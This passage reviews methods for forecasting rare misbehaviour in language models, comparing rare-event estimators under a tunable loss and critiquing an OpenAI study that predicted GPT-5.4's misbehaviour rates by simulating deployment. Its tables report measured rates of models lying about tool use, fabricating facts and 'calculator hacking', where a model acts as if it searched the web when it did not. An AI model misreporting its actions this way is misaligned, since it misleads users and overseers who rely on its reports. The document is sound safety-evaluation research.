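The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Forecasters still minimise their expected loss by reporting the true probability. With $\varepsilon$ set to a thousandth of the true probability, the losses are approximately:

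| Estimate | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Twice too high | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Half the true value | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| A tenth of the true value | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 59 | 993 |

The penalty for estimating zero is therefore largely a matter of choice. At $\alpha = 2$, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller makes that penalty about ten times larger. Parulekar and Liu report that their rankings stayed the same as $\varepsilon$ varied over four orders of magnitude, but that the top-ranked method changed with $\alpha$. Their new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies the probabilities together. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it beat the older methods on two of three models and tied on the other. With $\alpha = 2$, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate, and overestimates are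 penalized less at this setting. Importance sampling, which did best in the 2024 comparison, no longer came first without the fitted adjustment.

The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four events, so the estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%. All of these tests used the same small models and single-token events, so they don't show which method would work best for harmful responses from a large model.

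### Forecasting harm before a model's release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested forecasts of rare misbehaviour against what later happened in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last response and had the new model write a replacement. A grader model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. The researchers used the rate of each kind in the simulated responses as the forecast for real use.

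The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It improved the simulation afterwards and froze new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The team therefore made its forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release. To avoid rates of zero, it added half an event to each count, following the Jeffreys prior.

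These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, and four more were within a factor of five. The remaining forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, this forecast came from about three cases and its 95% interval would be 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, so chance couldn't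 explain the miss. Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real system. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had matched the real system perfectly.

They compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. When the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so couldn't show a change.

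The other baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation didn't beat it overall (P = 0.66), although it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to achieve because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the previous rates.

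The same grader produced both the forecast and actual rates, so a constant false-alarm rate would make the two look closer than they are. At rates of a few per 100,000, even a tiny false-alarm rate could account for much of the harm the grader counted.

### How many forecasts did the study test?

The study's 60 comparisons between forecast and actual rates cover 20 behaviours in each of three releases. The team made the forecasts for the two earlier releases in retrospect, so only the 20 for the latest release were blind.

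Those 20 forecasts aren't independent either. Nine were wrong by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, there would be a 1 in 256 chance of all nine going the same way. A shared cause is more likely, such as a simulation that leaves out conditions that lead to misbehaviour. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, 20 of them would provide about as much information as three independent ones.

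The test against the previous rates also depends heavily on a few behaviours, because its logarithmic score gives common behaviours much more influence than rare ones. Applying the formula for unequal clusters to the sizes of the score differences gives an effective number of about four behaviours. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average score. An earlier version of the analysis used 74 instead of 267.7 as the previous rate for fabricated facts, and correcting that one number raised the P-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

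Forecasting more behaviours for the same release would add little evidence about calibration if the errors share a cause. Blind forecasts for more releases would be a better test. OpenAI has since made pre-release estimates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5.
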